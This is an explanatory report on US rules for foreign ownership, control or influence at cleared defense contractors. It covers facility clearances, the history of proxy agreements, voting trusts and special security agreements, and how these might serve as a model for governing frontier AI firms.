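# Foreign-Ownership Agreements at US Defense Contractors as a Model for Governing AI Firms

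## What is foreign ownership, control or influence, and why does it block a clearance?

Some private companies that do classified work for the US government have a foreign parent, foreign shareholders or foreign lenders. An American company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power to decide company matters in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified contracts. The company cannot obtain the clearance it needs for classified work until that power is dealt with. Usually, the foreign owner and the company sign a government-approved agreement that lets the owner keep its investment but removes some or all of its authority over the company.

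*Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI*, a public guide from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most of the system, says that official policy is to allow foreign investment where national security permits, because foreign capital can help keep the country's industrial base healthy. The government wants the company's work and accepts foreign financing, provided the investor has no access to classified information. This is awkward because a company's owners ordinarily get to run it through the directors they elect, and running a company includes deciding who sees what.

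### The facility clearance

A facility clearance is the government's decision that a company may have access to classified information. Despite the name, the clearance belongs to the company, not to a building. The regulations now mostly use "entity eligibility determination", and MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025) recommended retiring the old term because it confuses newcomers. "Facility clearance" is still in common use.

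Clearances are granted under the National Industrial Security Program, which a 1993 executive order created to replace various agencies' separate programs. DCSA dates from 2019, when the Department of Defense merged the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, with two bodies involved in vetting individuals. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, serves 35 other agencies as well as its own department, and covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the federal government's classified contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Contractors and Efforts to Mitigate Foreign Influence* (2026) explains that an executive order gave the department the secondary title Department of War in September 2025. Official papers from 2026 use both names.

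A company cannot apply for a clearance by itself. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it, and there must be a genuine need for access. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the rulebook for cleared contractors, sets the other conditions. The company must exist under American law, be located on American territory and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for countering insider threats must each hold a personal clearance. A foreign arms maker therefore cannot hold a US facility clearance directly. It has to buy or found an American subsidiary, which then seeks the clearance under a foreign parent.

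Personal clearances for managers do not stop a foreign parent from controlling the company, because the parent can replace the managers. An owner with enough votes to elect the board can install a new chief executive, who can reassign the security officer or cut the budget for guarding the classified network. The operating manual therefore has a separate condition on ownership. It rules out a company when foreign power over it has reached "such a degree" that, in DCSA's judgment, a clearance would go against the national interest. A small foreign shareholding does not by itself rule a company out.

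### Power counts even when nobody uses it

A company is legally under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations, and using that power could lead to unauthorized access to classified information or harm the performance of a classified contract. This test appears in both the operating manual (section 117.11 of Title 32) and a companion rule for the whole executive branch, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* (section 2004.34).

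The second result can occur even if the owner never sees classified information. The owner could still close the production line for a missile part, leave a program without enough engineers, or sell the plant. Restricting access to documents would not prevent any of that, which is one reason the remedies govern the company's board as well as access to documents.

The power may be direct or indirect, and it may rest on shares, a contract or the ability to influence the appointment of even one director. The companion rule also covers power that a foreign interest holds "prospectively", meaning that the interest is not using it but could. The older and better-known wording is in *National Industrial Security Program* (2014), the Department of Defense's internal manual on FOCI, which counts a foreign interest's power "whether or not exercised".

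A radar company may well be under FOCI if a foreign fund owns 20 percent of it and has a contractual right to name one director, even if the fund has never named one and its managers have never called the chief executive. DCSA has to judge what the fund could do, and its past good behavior is weak evidence of how it would act under new owners or pressure from its home government.

The operating manual at one point uses "foreign government" where the companion rule uses "foreign interest". Taken literally, that wording would exclude private investors who exercise their power on their own behalf. DCSA does not appear to read it that way. *Getting a Facility Clearance & Considering FOCI* (Kitzman, 2025), a briefing by the agency's deputy assistant director for entity vetting, uses the older, broader definition, which includes both "foreign interest" and "whether or not exercised".

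Having found such power, DCSA weighs how much it matters. The regulations list eight factors, and officials must consider them together:

- the record of economic or government espionage against US targets
- any enforcement action for transferring technology without authorization
- the record of compliance with US laws, regulations and contracts
- the type and sensitivity of the information the company would see
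- the source, nature and extent of the foreign stake, including whether it is a majority or a minority and who sits at each level up to the ultimate parent
- the security agreements between the United States and the country concerned
- ownership or control by a foreign government, in whole or in part
- anything else that shows a foreign interest could control or influence the company

Officials have no formula for weighing these factors. A factor can count in a company's favor, for example if the parent is from a country with a close security relationship to the United States. The Department of Defense's manual also requires officials to consider any country other than the parent's home country that supplies a substantial share of the parent's revenue or has significant ties to it. If officials cannot identify who is behind a stake of 5 percent or more, for instance because an investment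 fund's participants are unknown, they may find the company ineligible for that reason alone.

Debt is not listed separately among the eight factors, but it falls under the extent of foreign influence and the final catch-all. A lender that can take over the company on default also has a kind of control.

### The form

DCSA learns most of this from the company. The Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025), or Standard Form 328 (SF 328), has nine yes-or-no questions in its May 2025 edition, which was revised in February 2026. A company must answer yes if any foreign person owns 5 percent or more of any class of its shares, if it owns 10 percent or more of a foreign business, or if foreign persons serve on its board or in its management. It must disclose debts to foreign persons, including debts to an American lender that foreigners own. It must also answer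 yes if a single foreign source provided 5 percent or more of its revenue or net income in the last fiscal year, or if foreign sources together provided 15 percent or more.

Question 4 repeats the legal test almost word for word. It covers any foreign person with the power, used or not, to control appointments to the board or management, or to direct any of the company's decisions or activities. The company must answer yes even if that power comes from a side contract and has nothing to do with shares.

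A company that answers yes is not disqualified, but it must attach documents, such as shareholder agreements, loan covenants and a chart of every entity above it, and DCSA then makes the judgment just described. A company can lose its clearance for a false answer, and knowingly giving one is a federal crime. Once cleared, a company must report significant changes within 30 days, a deadline that industry representatives asked DCSA to extend in March 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). DCSA also checks securities filings, news reports and intelligence, but it still relies heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

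### What happens if nobody fixes the problem

If DCSA finds that a company without a clearance is under FOCI, the company is ineligible for one until effective measures are in place. It may propose a plan and negotiate, but it ordinarily gets no access to classified information during the negotiations.

A company that already has a clearance is treated more leniently, because cutting it off could wreck a program the government needs. It must notify DCSA when it begins negotiating a sale or merger with a foreign buyer and send a plan for dealing with the buyer's power. The clearance may continue while the company negotiates in good faith, as long as there is no sign that classified information is at risk. If the company cannot or will not agree on a remedy, DCSA invalidates the clearance. Under the Department of Defense's manual, DCSA also invalidates the clearance if the parties close the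 deal before an acceptable agreement is in place. That invalidation lasts until the company has submitted an acceptable plan and accepted interim safeguards.

A company whose clearance is invalidated may not bid for or win new classified contracts, but it may continue existing ones if the agency that awarded them agrees. A firm that depends on defense work would gradually lose its business this way, so it has a strong reason to settle the terms before the deal closes. Revocation is the final step, used when no measure can remove the danger. The company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. A company that disputes a finding of FOCI, or the remedy DCSA wants, has 30 days to appeal to DCSA's director.

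If an agency badly needs a company that is unable or unwilling to accept any remedy, DCSA can still grant the company a limited clearance for one closely defined contract or purpose. The agency must usually accept the risk.

### The ladder of agreements

When the foreign influence comes from a loan or a contract, the remedy can be as simple as rewriting the loan or finding other customers. Foreign ownership requires more formal measures, which range from those that take little control away from the owner to those that take much more.

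| Measure | Ownership situation | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign shareholder has too few votes to elect a director and no other right to a seat | The board certifies that the shareholder will have no access to classified information |
| Security control agreement (SCA) | The foreign investor has a right to a board seat, but Americans control the company | The investor keeps its seat, and at least one approved outside director joins the board |
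| Special security agreement (SSA) | The foreign owner effectively owns or controls the company | The owner keeps a minority of board seats, and outside directors protect the classified work |
| Proxy agreement | The foreign owner effectively owns or controls the company | The owner keeps title to its shares but gives the votes to approved US citizens |
| Voting trust | The foreign owner effectively owns or controls the company | The owner transfers legal title to its shares to approved US citizens |

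The same ownership situation can lead to any of the last three measures, so the size of the stake doesn't determine which one a company gets. The choice usually depends on what information the company needs to see. Under a proxy agreement or a voting trust, a company can compete for any classified contract. Under an SSA, it generally needs an extra government finding, called a national interest determination, before it may see proscribed information, which includes top secret material, special access programs and nuclear weapons data. Foreign government ownership is another reason to use a proxy agreement or voting trust. Without one of these, a company that a foreign government controls needs a waiver from the Department of Defense before the department may award it a contract involving proscribed information.

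Officials describe the first three measures as "mitigating" foreign control and the last two as "negating" it. No measure follows automatically from the facts in the table, because DCSA can reject a plan that seems to fit, ask for changes or combine several measures.

### A separate review of the deal itself

A foreign buyer of an American defense company will often face a second review at the same time, by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). This group of agencies, chaired by the Treasury and including the Department of Defense, examines transactions that could give a foreign person control of a US business. It looks for any national security risk, whether or not the business handles secrets.

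The two reviews run under different legal powers and timelines, and satisfying CFIUS does not secure the target's clearance. However, DCSA must tell the department's CFIUS staff by the tenth day of the committee's review whether the target has a clearance, and it gives priority to any FOCI case still open at that point. CFIUS may not impose conditions to address a risk that other laws already handle adequately. CFIUS becomes involved because of a transaction, while DCSA's oversight lasts for as long as the company holds a clearance, and a new loan or shareholder can raise FOCI concerns again years later.

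Frontier AI firms, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are subject to the same FOCI rules as other cleared contractors, such as shipyards, when they want access to classified information. The first question for AI governance is whether these agreements could let such firms keep foreign investors' capital while keeping those investors out of the most dangerous decisions. The second is whether the same design could restrain a controlling American owner, whom the rules don't cover. Without the word "foreign," question 4 of the SF 328 would describe any American founder with a majority of the votes.

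## How did the United States arrive at these agreements?

The Department of Defense developed its agreements one at a time over about thirty years, usually in response to a foreign owner whom the existing rules did not fit. The oldest form, the board resolution, dates from the 1950s and suits a minority shareholder. It does not work against a majority owner, who can replace the directors who passed it. With the later forms, the department was trying to deal with majority owners. *A Quality Security Countermeasures Process for Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (Muscat, 1994) gives a date for each form. Muscat sat on the task force of officials and contractors that designed today's national program.

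In the 1960s, when the United States and Canada were producing weapons together, the department introduced the reciprocal clearance. If an allied government vouched for the parent company, the American subsidiary could see classified information that the United States was willing to release to that government. The clearance didn't help a company whose work the United States kept secret from that ally.

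The voting trust dates from 1968, when the department faced its first case of 100 percent foreign ownership. The proxy agreement followed in the 1970s, and Muscat thought investors found it easier to accept because they kept title to their shares. GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996) reported no security difference between the two, and officials and companies said the choice depended largely on taxes.

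Some owners refused both. Until 1984, a military command could keep such a company working by certifying that it needed the product and taking full responsibility for the secrets involved. Officials quoted in GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1990) thought this had happened perhaps 12 times in 30 years.

### The first special security agreement

By the early 1980s, foreign-owned firms were criticizing voting trusts and proxy agreements, and some officials worried that the policy was too rigid for unusual cases. The Department of Defense set up a panel, which came up with the special security agreement (SSA). GAO dates the SSA to November 1983, but the department was already circulating a description of it that summer in *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence (FOCI)* (1983).

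The department approved the first SSA in March 1984, for the American subsidiary of a British company that GAO did not name. The parent had turned down both a voting trust and a proxy agreement because it thought they would impede operations unacceptably. The SSA let it keep some control over the business through its seats on the board.

Under the 1983 policy, the Pentagon or the military agency that wanted a foreign-owned company's work had to find that clearing the company would serve the national interest. Access to classified information would normally stop at the secret level, or at confidential (the lowest level) if the owner's country had only a general security agreement with the United States. A March 1984 bulletin explained that a company met the national interest test if the need for it was critical and no American-owned supplier could do the job.

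Officials in the Secretary of Defense's office argued that SSAs gave the government more control than the old exceptions had. This was probably true for any single company, since an SSA at least put approved directors on the board. But the exceptions had been rare, while 20 companies were working under SSAs by November 1989. The department had approved ten of those agreements since the beginning of 1988.

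The conditions had also begun to loosen. Three of the 20 agreements allowed access to top secret information. Another three allowed secret work for companies whose owners came from countries without the required reciprocal agreement. Security officials in the military services complained that procurement offices asked to keep foreign-owned suppliers without always looking for American ones. In one case, the Air Force sponsored a ten-year SSA at the top secret level while several Navy commands had serious concerns about using an SSA for the same company. Army and Navy officials told GAO that the Air Force's decision had made it harder for them to demand a proxy agreement or voting trust. They settled for an SSA limited to secret information and a maximum of five years.

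That owner was in a strong bargaining position because parts of the government said they could not perform some missions if they had to find new suppliers. The owner of a frontier AI firm would have the same advantage if agencies came to depend on its models before anyone settled the terms of control.

The services regarded the SSA as a last resort. A 1989 Army memorandum described foreign control under an SSA as "not negated, but rather accepted as a risk/hazard". Critics pointed out that directors and employees still owed their positions to the foreign owner and might give in to pressure. The Secretary's office replied that overly strict rules could deprive the United States of foreign technology and money. No official GAO interviewed knew of any leak of classified information under an SSA, but this is weak evidence that the agreements worked. Kelley (1992), testifying for GAO two years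 later in *Defense Industrial Security*, stressed that GAO had never determined whether they did.

### Thomson-CSF and LTV

The dispute became public in 1992, when Thomson-CSF, a French defense electronics company, tried to buy the missile business of LTV, an American steel and defense company that had been in bankruptcy proceedings since 1986. The Carlyle Group, an American investment firm, bid alongside Thomson for LTV's aircraft business.

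Thomson first offered $280 million. It planned to sell a 15 percent stake to Hughes Aircraft, whose chairman would join a special security committee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bidding War Heats Up for LTV Aerospace Unit*. On April 10 the bankruptcy judge accepted a joint $450 million offer over a lower one from Lockheed and Martin Marietta. The Congressional Research Service (1992) put the missile division's share at $300 million.

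Thomson wanted an SSA, which would give it some say in running the business it was buying. In May, however, the Pentagon told Congress that Thomson would need a voting trust or proxy agreement for any LTV contract involving proscribed information. LTV had a good deal of such work, including top secret programs and work involving nuclear weapons data. The department had made exceptions for companies with SSAs before, but Thomson was owned by a foreign state.

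Kelley described how the French government controlled Thomson-CSF. The state owned nearly all of a holding company, Thomson S.A., which had 56 percent of Thomson-CSF's ordinary shares and almost 72 percent of its votes. The holding company elected ten of Thomson-CSF's 15 directors, two of whom were ministry officials. British competition authorities had looked at Thomson-CSF a year earlier and concluded that the French government could intervene in its management as it saw fit, though they had seen no evidence that the company followed a state plan. The government's funding also gave it influence. It had put 3 billion francs into the holding company since 1988, and Kelley questioned whether any of the Pentagon's agreements could offset that influence.

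Lockheed and Martin Marietta, the losing bidders, led the opposition to the sale, so it was not only about security. The Los Angeles Times reported in June that opponents in Congress were citing a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, which reportedly concluded that the sale would pass secret missile technology to France. The Senate voted 93 to 4 for a nonbinding resolution condemning the deal. Just before the Fourth of July, according to Time's *C'est Non!*, CFIUS voted to recommend that President George H. W. Bush reject the purchase. By the beginning of August, Aviation Week (1992) was reporting that Thomson had dropped its bid.

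Muscat attributes the collapse to the Pentagon's insistence on a voting trust or proxy agreement. That was an obstacle, since Thomson would have spent $300 million on a business it could not run. But with CFIUS and nearly the whole Senate against the sale, it is far from clear that accepting a proxy agreement would have saved it. The delay did not hurt LTV's creditors. The Los Angeles Times reported that by mid-August a group of Loral, Northrop and Carlyle had bid $475 million for the missile and aircraft businesses. Loral eventually got the missile business.

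Congress responded that October in the annual defense authorization act. A new section, 10 U.S.C. 2536 (now 10 U.S.C. 4874), prohibited the Department of Defense from awarding a company a contract that requires access to proscribed information if the company is owned by an entity that a foreign government controls. The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban if the contract is essential to national security. The Pentagon's position on Thomson is therefore close to the legal default for state-controlled buyers.

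Private foreign owners avoided similar treatment. In August 1992 a Pentagon official issued interim guidance that favored using voting trusts and proxy agreements much more widely. Many people in government, industry and allied countries considered the guidance unworkable, and it was later described as a "strawman" meant to start discussion.

### One program for the whole government

The government was already rewriting its industrial security rules to cut costs. Companies that worked for several agencies had to follow overlapping and sometimes conflicting regulations. Fourteen large aerospace firms reported spending about $800 million on security in 1989. They could have saved an estimated $120 million if every agency had used the same standard for background investigations.

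President Bush signed Executive Order 12829 on January 6, 1993, creating the National Industrial Security Program. The Department of Defense led the program, and the Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversaw it. The Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the intelligence agencies kept authority over their own kinds of secrets.

The first operating manual came out in early 1995, about a year later than planned. Its provisions on foreign ownership largely repeated the Pentagon's existing ones, but GAO noted a change in the owner's favor. The new manual allowed trustees to consult the foreign owner, which the old regulation had prohibited.

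### How the SSA became the usual form

By then the SSA had overtaken the older agreements, as GAO's counts from these years show.

| Date | SSAs | Proxy agreements | Voting trusts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | 20 | 20 | 8 | GAO (1990) |
| April 1991 | 27 | no figure | no figure | Kelley |
| August 1994 | 33 | 15 | 6 | GAO (1996) |

The biggest defense mergers of the 1990s came too late to explain these counts. Lockheed and Martin Marietta combined in 1995, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, both after the last count. Foreign buyers did pick up some of the defense divisions that American companies sold as military budgets shrank after the Cold War. But British owners already held ten of the 20 companies under SSAs in 1989, and a British parent had been the first to get one.

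The mergers probably mattered more for the size of the companies involved. In 1994 the largest foreign-owned contractor under any of the three agreements was a computer services firm with a proxy agreement. It held $2.5 billion of the $5.4 billion in classified contracts held by all contractors under these agreements, so the SSA was the most common form but may not have covered most of the work. Larger British purchases followed, including Rolls-Royce's takeover of the Allison engine company in 1995 and a series of acquisitions by BAE Systems, whose American subsidiary operates under an SSA.

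Later official figures are harder to use. The Department of Defense listed 16 SSAs, nine proxy agreements, five security control agreements and no voting trusts for 2011. It was estimating the cost of background investigations, and the figures may cover only that year's cases, so they don't show that the number of SSAs had fallen since 1994.

### From manual to regulation

For decades, the rules bound companies by contract. A company seeking a clearance signed a security agreement promising to follow the department's manual, including later revisions required for national security. Officials followed a separate regulation on how to judge foreign ownership.

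Even after the 1993 order, the other agencies that relied on the Department of Defense for clearances had no uniform way of handling foreign ownership. The department put its procedures into the Code of Federal Regulations in April 2014 for that reason, and because the policy was more than 20 years old. The 2014 rule set procedures for officials and placed no new duties on contractors.

In May 2018, the Information Security Oversight Office changed the companion rule for the whole executive branch. Companies and law firms had urged the office to abolish national interest determinations for SSA companies. It refused, saying that some categories of secrets required their own assessment, but it sped up the process. That August, Congress abolished the requirement for certain companies with owners in closely allied countries.

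The rule that carried out this change was published in December 2020 and took effect in February 2021. It also turned the contractors' operating manual into a federal regulation. Some allied-owned companies under SSAs could now see top secret information without a national interest finding, which every SSA had needed in 1984, even for secret work.

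## How do voting trusts and proxy agreements take control from a foreign owner?

Voting trusts and proxy agreements both give approved American citizens the votes attached to a foreign owner's shares. The company can then compete for any classified contract, though the law firm Arnold & Porter (2009) notes that officials may refuse even these arrangements.

DCSA's online guide, *Mitigation Agreements*, calls voting trusts and proxy agreements "substantially identical". The agency's template, *Proxy Agreement with Respect to Capital Stock of (Company)*, sets out clause by clause how an owner loses control. Suppose a foreign parent owns 100 percent of an American radar maker and signs this agreement.

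### Choosing the holders

The parent first nominates at least three people as proxy holders. Each must be a US citizen who lives in the United States and can get a clearance, and none may have had any contractual, financial or employment relationship with the radar maker, the parent or its other companies. The Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, applied the same test to a nominee's immediate family, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding FOCI*. It kept no list of suitable people, so companies had to find their own. DCSA must approve the nominees before they take office.

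The foreign parent picks the holders who will replace it, but it can't easily remove them. It may dismiss a holder on its own authority only for gross negligence or willful misconduct, and it must give DCSA 20 days' notice. With DCSA's permission, it may also remove a holder for violating the agreement, including by failing to protect the parent's legitimate economic interests. The parent negotiates the holders' pay at the start but can't change it during their tenure, so it can't use pay to reward or punish them.

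When a holder leaves, the remaining holders nominate a successor. The parent may not suggest candidates, but it may veto a nominee without giving a reason. If it vetoes three in a row, the third nominee takes the seat anyway with DCSA's approval, unless the parent appeals to DCSA and shows reasonable cause. The parent's influence over who votes its shares therefore fades as the original holders leave. It chooses holders again only if all three seats are empty at once, and then it picks only two.

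Leonardo DRS, an Italian-owned defense company, has an agreement that differs from the template on this point. The owner appoints the successors too, according to the *Form 8-K* (2025) that the company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### Moving the votes

Voting trusts and proxy agreements differ only in who holds legal title to the shares. In a voting trust, the trustees hold title and vote as owners, while in a proxy agreement the foreign parent remains the legal owner and the proxy holders vote on its behalf.

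Shareholders can ordinarily revoke a proxy, which would make it useless against a controlling owner. The parent therefore agrees to end the proxy holders' powers only in the ways the agreement allows. It also prints a notice of the proxy on its share certificates and deposits them with the proxy holders. If the radar maker issues the parent more shares, those come under the same terms. The parent keeps legal title to its shares, but this gives it little more than it would have under a trust.

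The radar maker, the holders, the Department of Defense and every company in the chain up to the ultimate parent sign the agreement. The companies in the chain promise not to seek classified information or try to control classified work. Without their signatures, a company two levels up might argue that it had never given up anything.

### Running the company

All the holders become directors and may appoint or remove the other directors as they please, so three holders can control a board of nine. The parent has no representative on the board, and the Defense Security Service did not allow anyone to be an officer or director of both companies.

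The holders vote the shares as if they were "the absolute owners". They must meet at least four times a year, and a majority decides. They don't have to manage the factory themselves, but they are responsible for appointing managers who will act independently of the parent. If the parent tries to influence a decision outside the permitted channels, the holders must report it to DCSA.

After a serious breach, the department can cancel the radar maker's classified contracts or move them to another company at the radar maker's expense. It can also revoke the radar maker's clearance and bar it from all government contracts. These penalties would damage the parent's investment, so the parent has good reason to comply. But if the government had no other supplier for the radar, the penalties would hurt the government too, which would make the harshest ones less credible.

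### "The status of a beneficiary"

The Code of Federal Regulations requires the holders or trustees to take full responsibility for the owner's votes, so that the owner keeps only "the status of a beneficiary". The phrase comes from trust law, in which a trustee manages property and a beneficiary receives the income from it. It applies literally to a voting trust but only by analogy to a proxy agreement, because under a proxy agreement the parent still owns the shares. In both cases, the parent can profit from the radar business but has no say in how the managers run it.

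The holders collect any cash dividends and pass them on to the parent, but the parent can't demand a dividend because the board decides whether to declare one.

The company may also send the parent financial data in a format that DCSA accepts. If the parent has written questions about the data, the company must answer them through the holders. An auditor chosen by the holders examines the books every year, and the parent receives the report after the holders remove anything it isn't allowed to see. The parent meets the holders once a year, or more often if all of them agree. DCSA must approve the agenda in advance, and the holders may ignore the parent's suggestions.

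The parent still keeps more than the word "beneficiary" suggests. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) more accurately described these agreements as ones in which the owner gives up "most ownership rights". The parent retains power over a few decisions that could end or fundamentally change its investment.

### The five reserved decisions

The regulation allows an agreement to require the owner's consent for decisions such as the five below. It doesn't explain the list, but the reasons are fairly easy to work out.

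- **Selling the company's assets, or a substantial part of them.** Otherwise the holders could turn the radar business into cash at a price set by people with none of their own money in it.
- **Pledging or mortgaging the assets or shares.** A lender that the company failed to repay could seize them. The template exempts borrowing for working capital and capital improvements, which the company may need to keep operating.
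- **Merging, consolidating or reorganizing.** The parent bought a radar maker and could find itself with a small stake in something else.
- **Dissolving the company.** The parent would get only what was left after the creditors had taken their share.
- **Filing for bankruptcy.** Shareholders are last in line for payment and often lose everything.

Under the template, any of these actions is void if the holders take it without the parent's written approval. The template is stricter about sales than the regulation is, because it covers disposals of capital assets of any size. Read literally, it would require the holders to get the parent's consent to sell an old milling machine. The Leonardo DRS agreement avoids this by setting thresholds of 2 percent of the previous year's revenue for a single deal and 5 percent for a year's deals combined, which also apply to purchases.

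The template lets the holders vote to increase the company's capital stock, which isn't on the list of decisions reserved for the parent. Selling new shares to someone else would dilute the parent's stake. The parent's main protection would be the holders' duty to look after its economic interests, which applies only as far as security allows.

Under DCSA's template, the parent can start a sale, a merger or a dissolution as well as block one. If it asks for one in writing, the holders must take whatever steps are needed to recommend or approve it. They consult the parent first, partly to make sure that the transaction complies with US law. The parent still can't order operating changes, such as a second shift at the radar factory. DCSA's guide describes the reserved decisions purely as matters that need the owner's approval, which suggests that the parent can only block them.

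The owner's power to request the company's dissolution creates a security problem, because the owner could threaten to use it and the holders might give way on some other matter to prevent that. Closing the radar maker halfway through a classified contract would also harm the contract's performance, which is one of the two dangers the FOCI rules are meant to prevent. The template has no explicit exception for this case. The holders must put the US national interest first, and the department has the final word on what the agreement means, so the holders would probably take such a request straight to DCSA. The text doesn't make clear whether the owner's request would prevail.

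### A company that can survive alone

Even without votes, the parent could get its way if the radar maker still depended on it for loans, parts or its payroll system, because it could threaten to withhold them. The regulation therefore requires the company to be organized, structured and financed so that it can operate as a viable business independently of its foreign owner. Under the template, the department must be satisfied that the company is financially self-reliant and that its operations are separate from the parent's. DCSA's guide lists no equivalent condition for an SSA.

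This separation can extend to administrative services. *Receipt of Administrative Services*, from DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, limited the administrative help a parent could provide to a few areas, such as health insurance and retirement plans. Under the current template, which is more flexible, the radar maker may share staff or other services with its parent if DCSA approves a plan first. It may also buy components from the parent on ordinary commercial terms if a majority of the government security committee agrees. That committee consists of the holders and any cleared officers who sit on the board.

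A company that designs and builds its own radars could probably meet the condition. One that mostly assembles the parent's designs from the parent's parts would find it much harder, even with excellent proxy holders. The company could also run short of money later, because the template doesn't require the parent to invest more, and a parent with no say in the business may not want to.

### The five-year term

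DCSA's guide gives both forms a term of five years. The parent does not regain its votes when the term ends, because under the template the agreement continues in successive 30-day periods until the parties sign a new one. The parent and the company must propose a replacement at least 90 days before the five years are up, along with an updated description of the foreign ownership.

Only DCSA can end the agreement. It may do so at any time if the company no longer needs a clearance or no longer needs the agreement to keep one, and for any reason once five years have passed. The parent and the company may also petition for an earlier end if they fully disclose why. The department may refuse only if national security requires the agreement to continue, but the department itself decides whether it does. The most reliable way for a parent to regain its votes is to have the company give up classified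 work.

### What the radar maker's parent can do

If profits fall and the parent wants to replace the chief executive, it can't do so itself. It may complain at the annual meeting, but the holders can keep the chief executive anyway. If it phones one of them to demand a dismissal, it risks being reported to DCSA. Its strongest option is to petition DCSA to remove a holder for failing to protect the parent's economic interests. It would have to show more than a disagreement over management, and if it won, the remaining holders would nominate the replacement holder.

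The parent also suspects that one classified program is losing money and asks to see its margins. The parent can see the company's overall results, and some agreements allow more. Leonardo DRS, for example, may report results to its owner for each line of business. But the holders can't give the parent a figure that is classified or that would reveal classified facts, such as how many radars the government is buying. It's less clear whether the parent could see an unclassified margin, because the template lets the company share financial data but doesn't entitle the parent to every number, and DCSA has to accept the format. The parent would probably see the program only as part of a larger total. If that total dropped, the parent could ask why in writing, and the holders would have to answer without disclosing anything classified.

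Finally, if the parent decides to sell, it can sell its shares without the holders' consent, provided it tells DCSA in writing before signing a sales agreement. It can also ask the holders to approve a sale of the business itself. The holders can't sell the parent's shares. The parent may have trouble getting a good price, though, because it has never seen the classified contracts and can't show them to bidders. If the buyer is an American company free of foreign control, DCSA can end the proxy agreement, and the buyer gets the votes along with the shares. A foreign buyer would take the shares subject to the same proxy and would need DCSA's agreement to any other arrangement.

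## How do special security agreements let a foreign owner keep a voice?

A parent that bought a radar maker to run it may refuse to hand its votes to three outsiders. Its usual alternative is a special security agreement (SSA), which lets it keep its votes and send its own representatives to the board. They help decide commercial radar prices, hiring and product development. In exchange, the parent accepts a minority of the seats and stays away from classified information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the owner keeps "a direct voice in the entity's business management".

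A special security agreement lets a foreign owner influence the contractor mainly through its board. Law Insider, a contract database, has a copy of one signed example, *Special Security Agreement* (2007). The parties were the Department of Defense, a Maryland contractor called SFA, Inc. and the chain of companies that owned it, up to a parent in Luxembourg. The owners promised to take part in SFA's business only through its board and committees, except where the agreement expressly allowed otherwise. An executive in Luxembourg who phoned SFA's sales manager with instructions would probably have broken that promise.

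### Who sits on the board

According to DCSA's guide, the usual board has three outside directors, one or two officers of the company and one or two inside directors. The outside directors are approved US citizens who must be as independent of the company and its owner as proxy holders are. The officers also hold clearances, but they are the company's own managers. The inside directors represent the owner and get no clearance for the role, even if they are American. Arnold & Porter notes that they may not chair the board or work for the company.

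The limit on inside directors has become stricter. Under the SFA agreement, they could not outnumber the outside directors and officers combined. With three outside directors and one officer on the board, SFA's owner could have filled four of the eight seats and had a majority whenever the officer agreed with it. In September 2009, a Pentagon directive required the outside directors alone to outnumber the inside directors. The Department of Defense's 2014 manual kept that rule, and *DCSA Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Update* (Kitzman, 2023) listed it among the basic features of an SSA. It seems wise to stop counting the officers as a check on the owner, since they work for a company it owns.

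DCSA can go further and require the outside directors to form a majority of the whole board if the company's access to classified information makes the risk high enough. Otherwise, the usual boards give these totals:

| Officers | Inside directors | Outside directors' votes | Owner's votes if every officer joins it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
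| 2 | 2 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The outside directors hold a majority by themselves only on the smallest board. On a board of six, the owner and the officers can together tie the vote. A tie ordinarily defeats a motion, so they can block a decision but cannot pass one.

### A vote on a board of seven

Suppose the radar maker has the largest of these boards, with three outside directors, two officers and two inside directors. The parent wants the company to stop making weather radars and spend the money on airport radars. If all seven directors attend and a simple majority decides, the proposal needs four votes to pass.

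The inside directors have two votes, so they lose five to two on their own and four to three if one officer joins them. If both officers join them, they win four to three, even if every outside director is opposed. The outside directors need only one officer to win. The parent could also seek votes among the outside directors, but the officers are the more obvious allies.

That may be innocent, since managers and owners often agree about which products will sell. But the officers also owe their board seats to the parent. Under the SFA agreement, the parent appointed the whole board and could remove an officer from the board for any reason that state law and the company's own rules allowed. The Defense Security Service's *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018) acknowledged that the agency could approve or disapprove only the outside directors and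 proxy holders on a board. Officers must qualify for a clearance, but that process doesn't test whether they would stand up to the owner over a product line.

Attendance can also change the result. SFA's board needed a majority of its members for a quorum, including at least one inside and one outside director. If the radar maker had the same rule, four directors could hold a valid meeting. With two inside directors, one officer and one outside director present, the parent would need only the officer's vote for a majority. The parent could also stop the board from acting by telling both inside directors to stay away. The three outside directors could do the same if they were all absent.

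### Matters outside the vote

The parent can't get classified information by winning a board vote four to three. SFA's board had to pass a resolution excluding the owners from classified and export-controlled information, and it could not repeal or amend that resolution without the Defense Security Service's approval. The parent had to pass a matching resolution, in which it also promised not to try to influence SFA's classified contracts.

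Classified matters go to the government security committee, which consists of the outside directors and the cleared officers. At the radar maker, the three outside directors who lost the vote on weather radars could outvote the two officers on this committee. The SFA agreement did not require an inside director for the committee's quorum, so the parent could not stop the committee's work by keeping its inside directors away.

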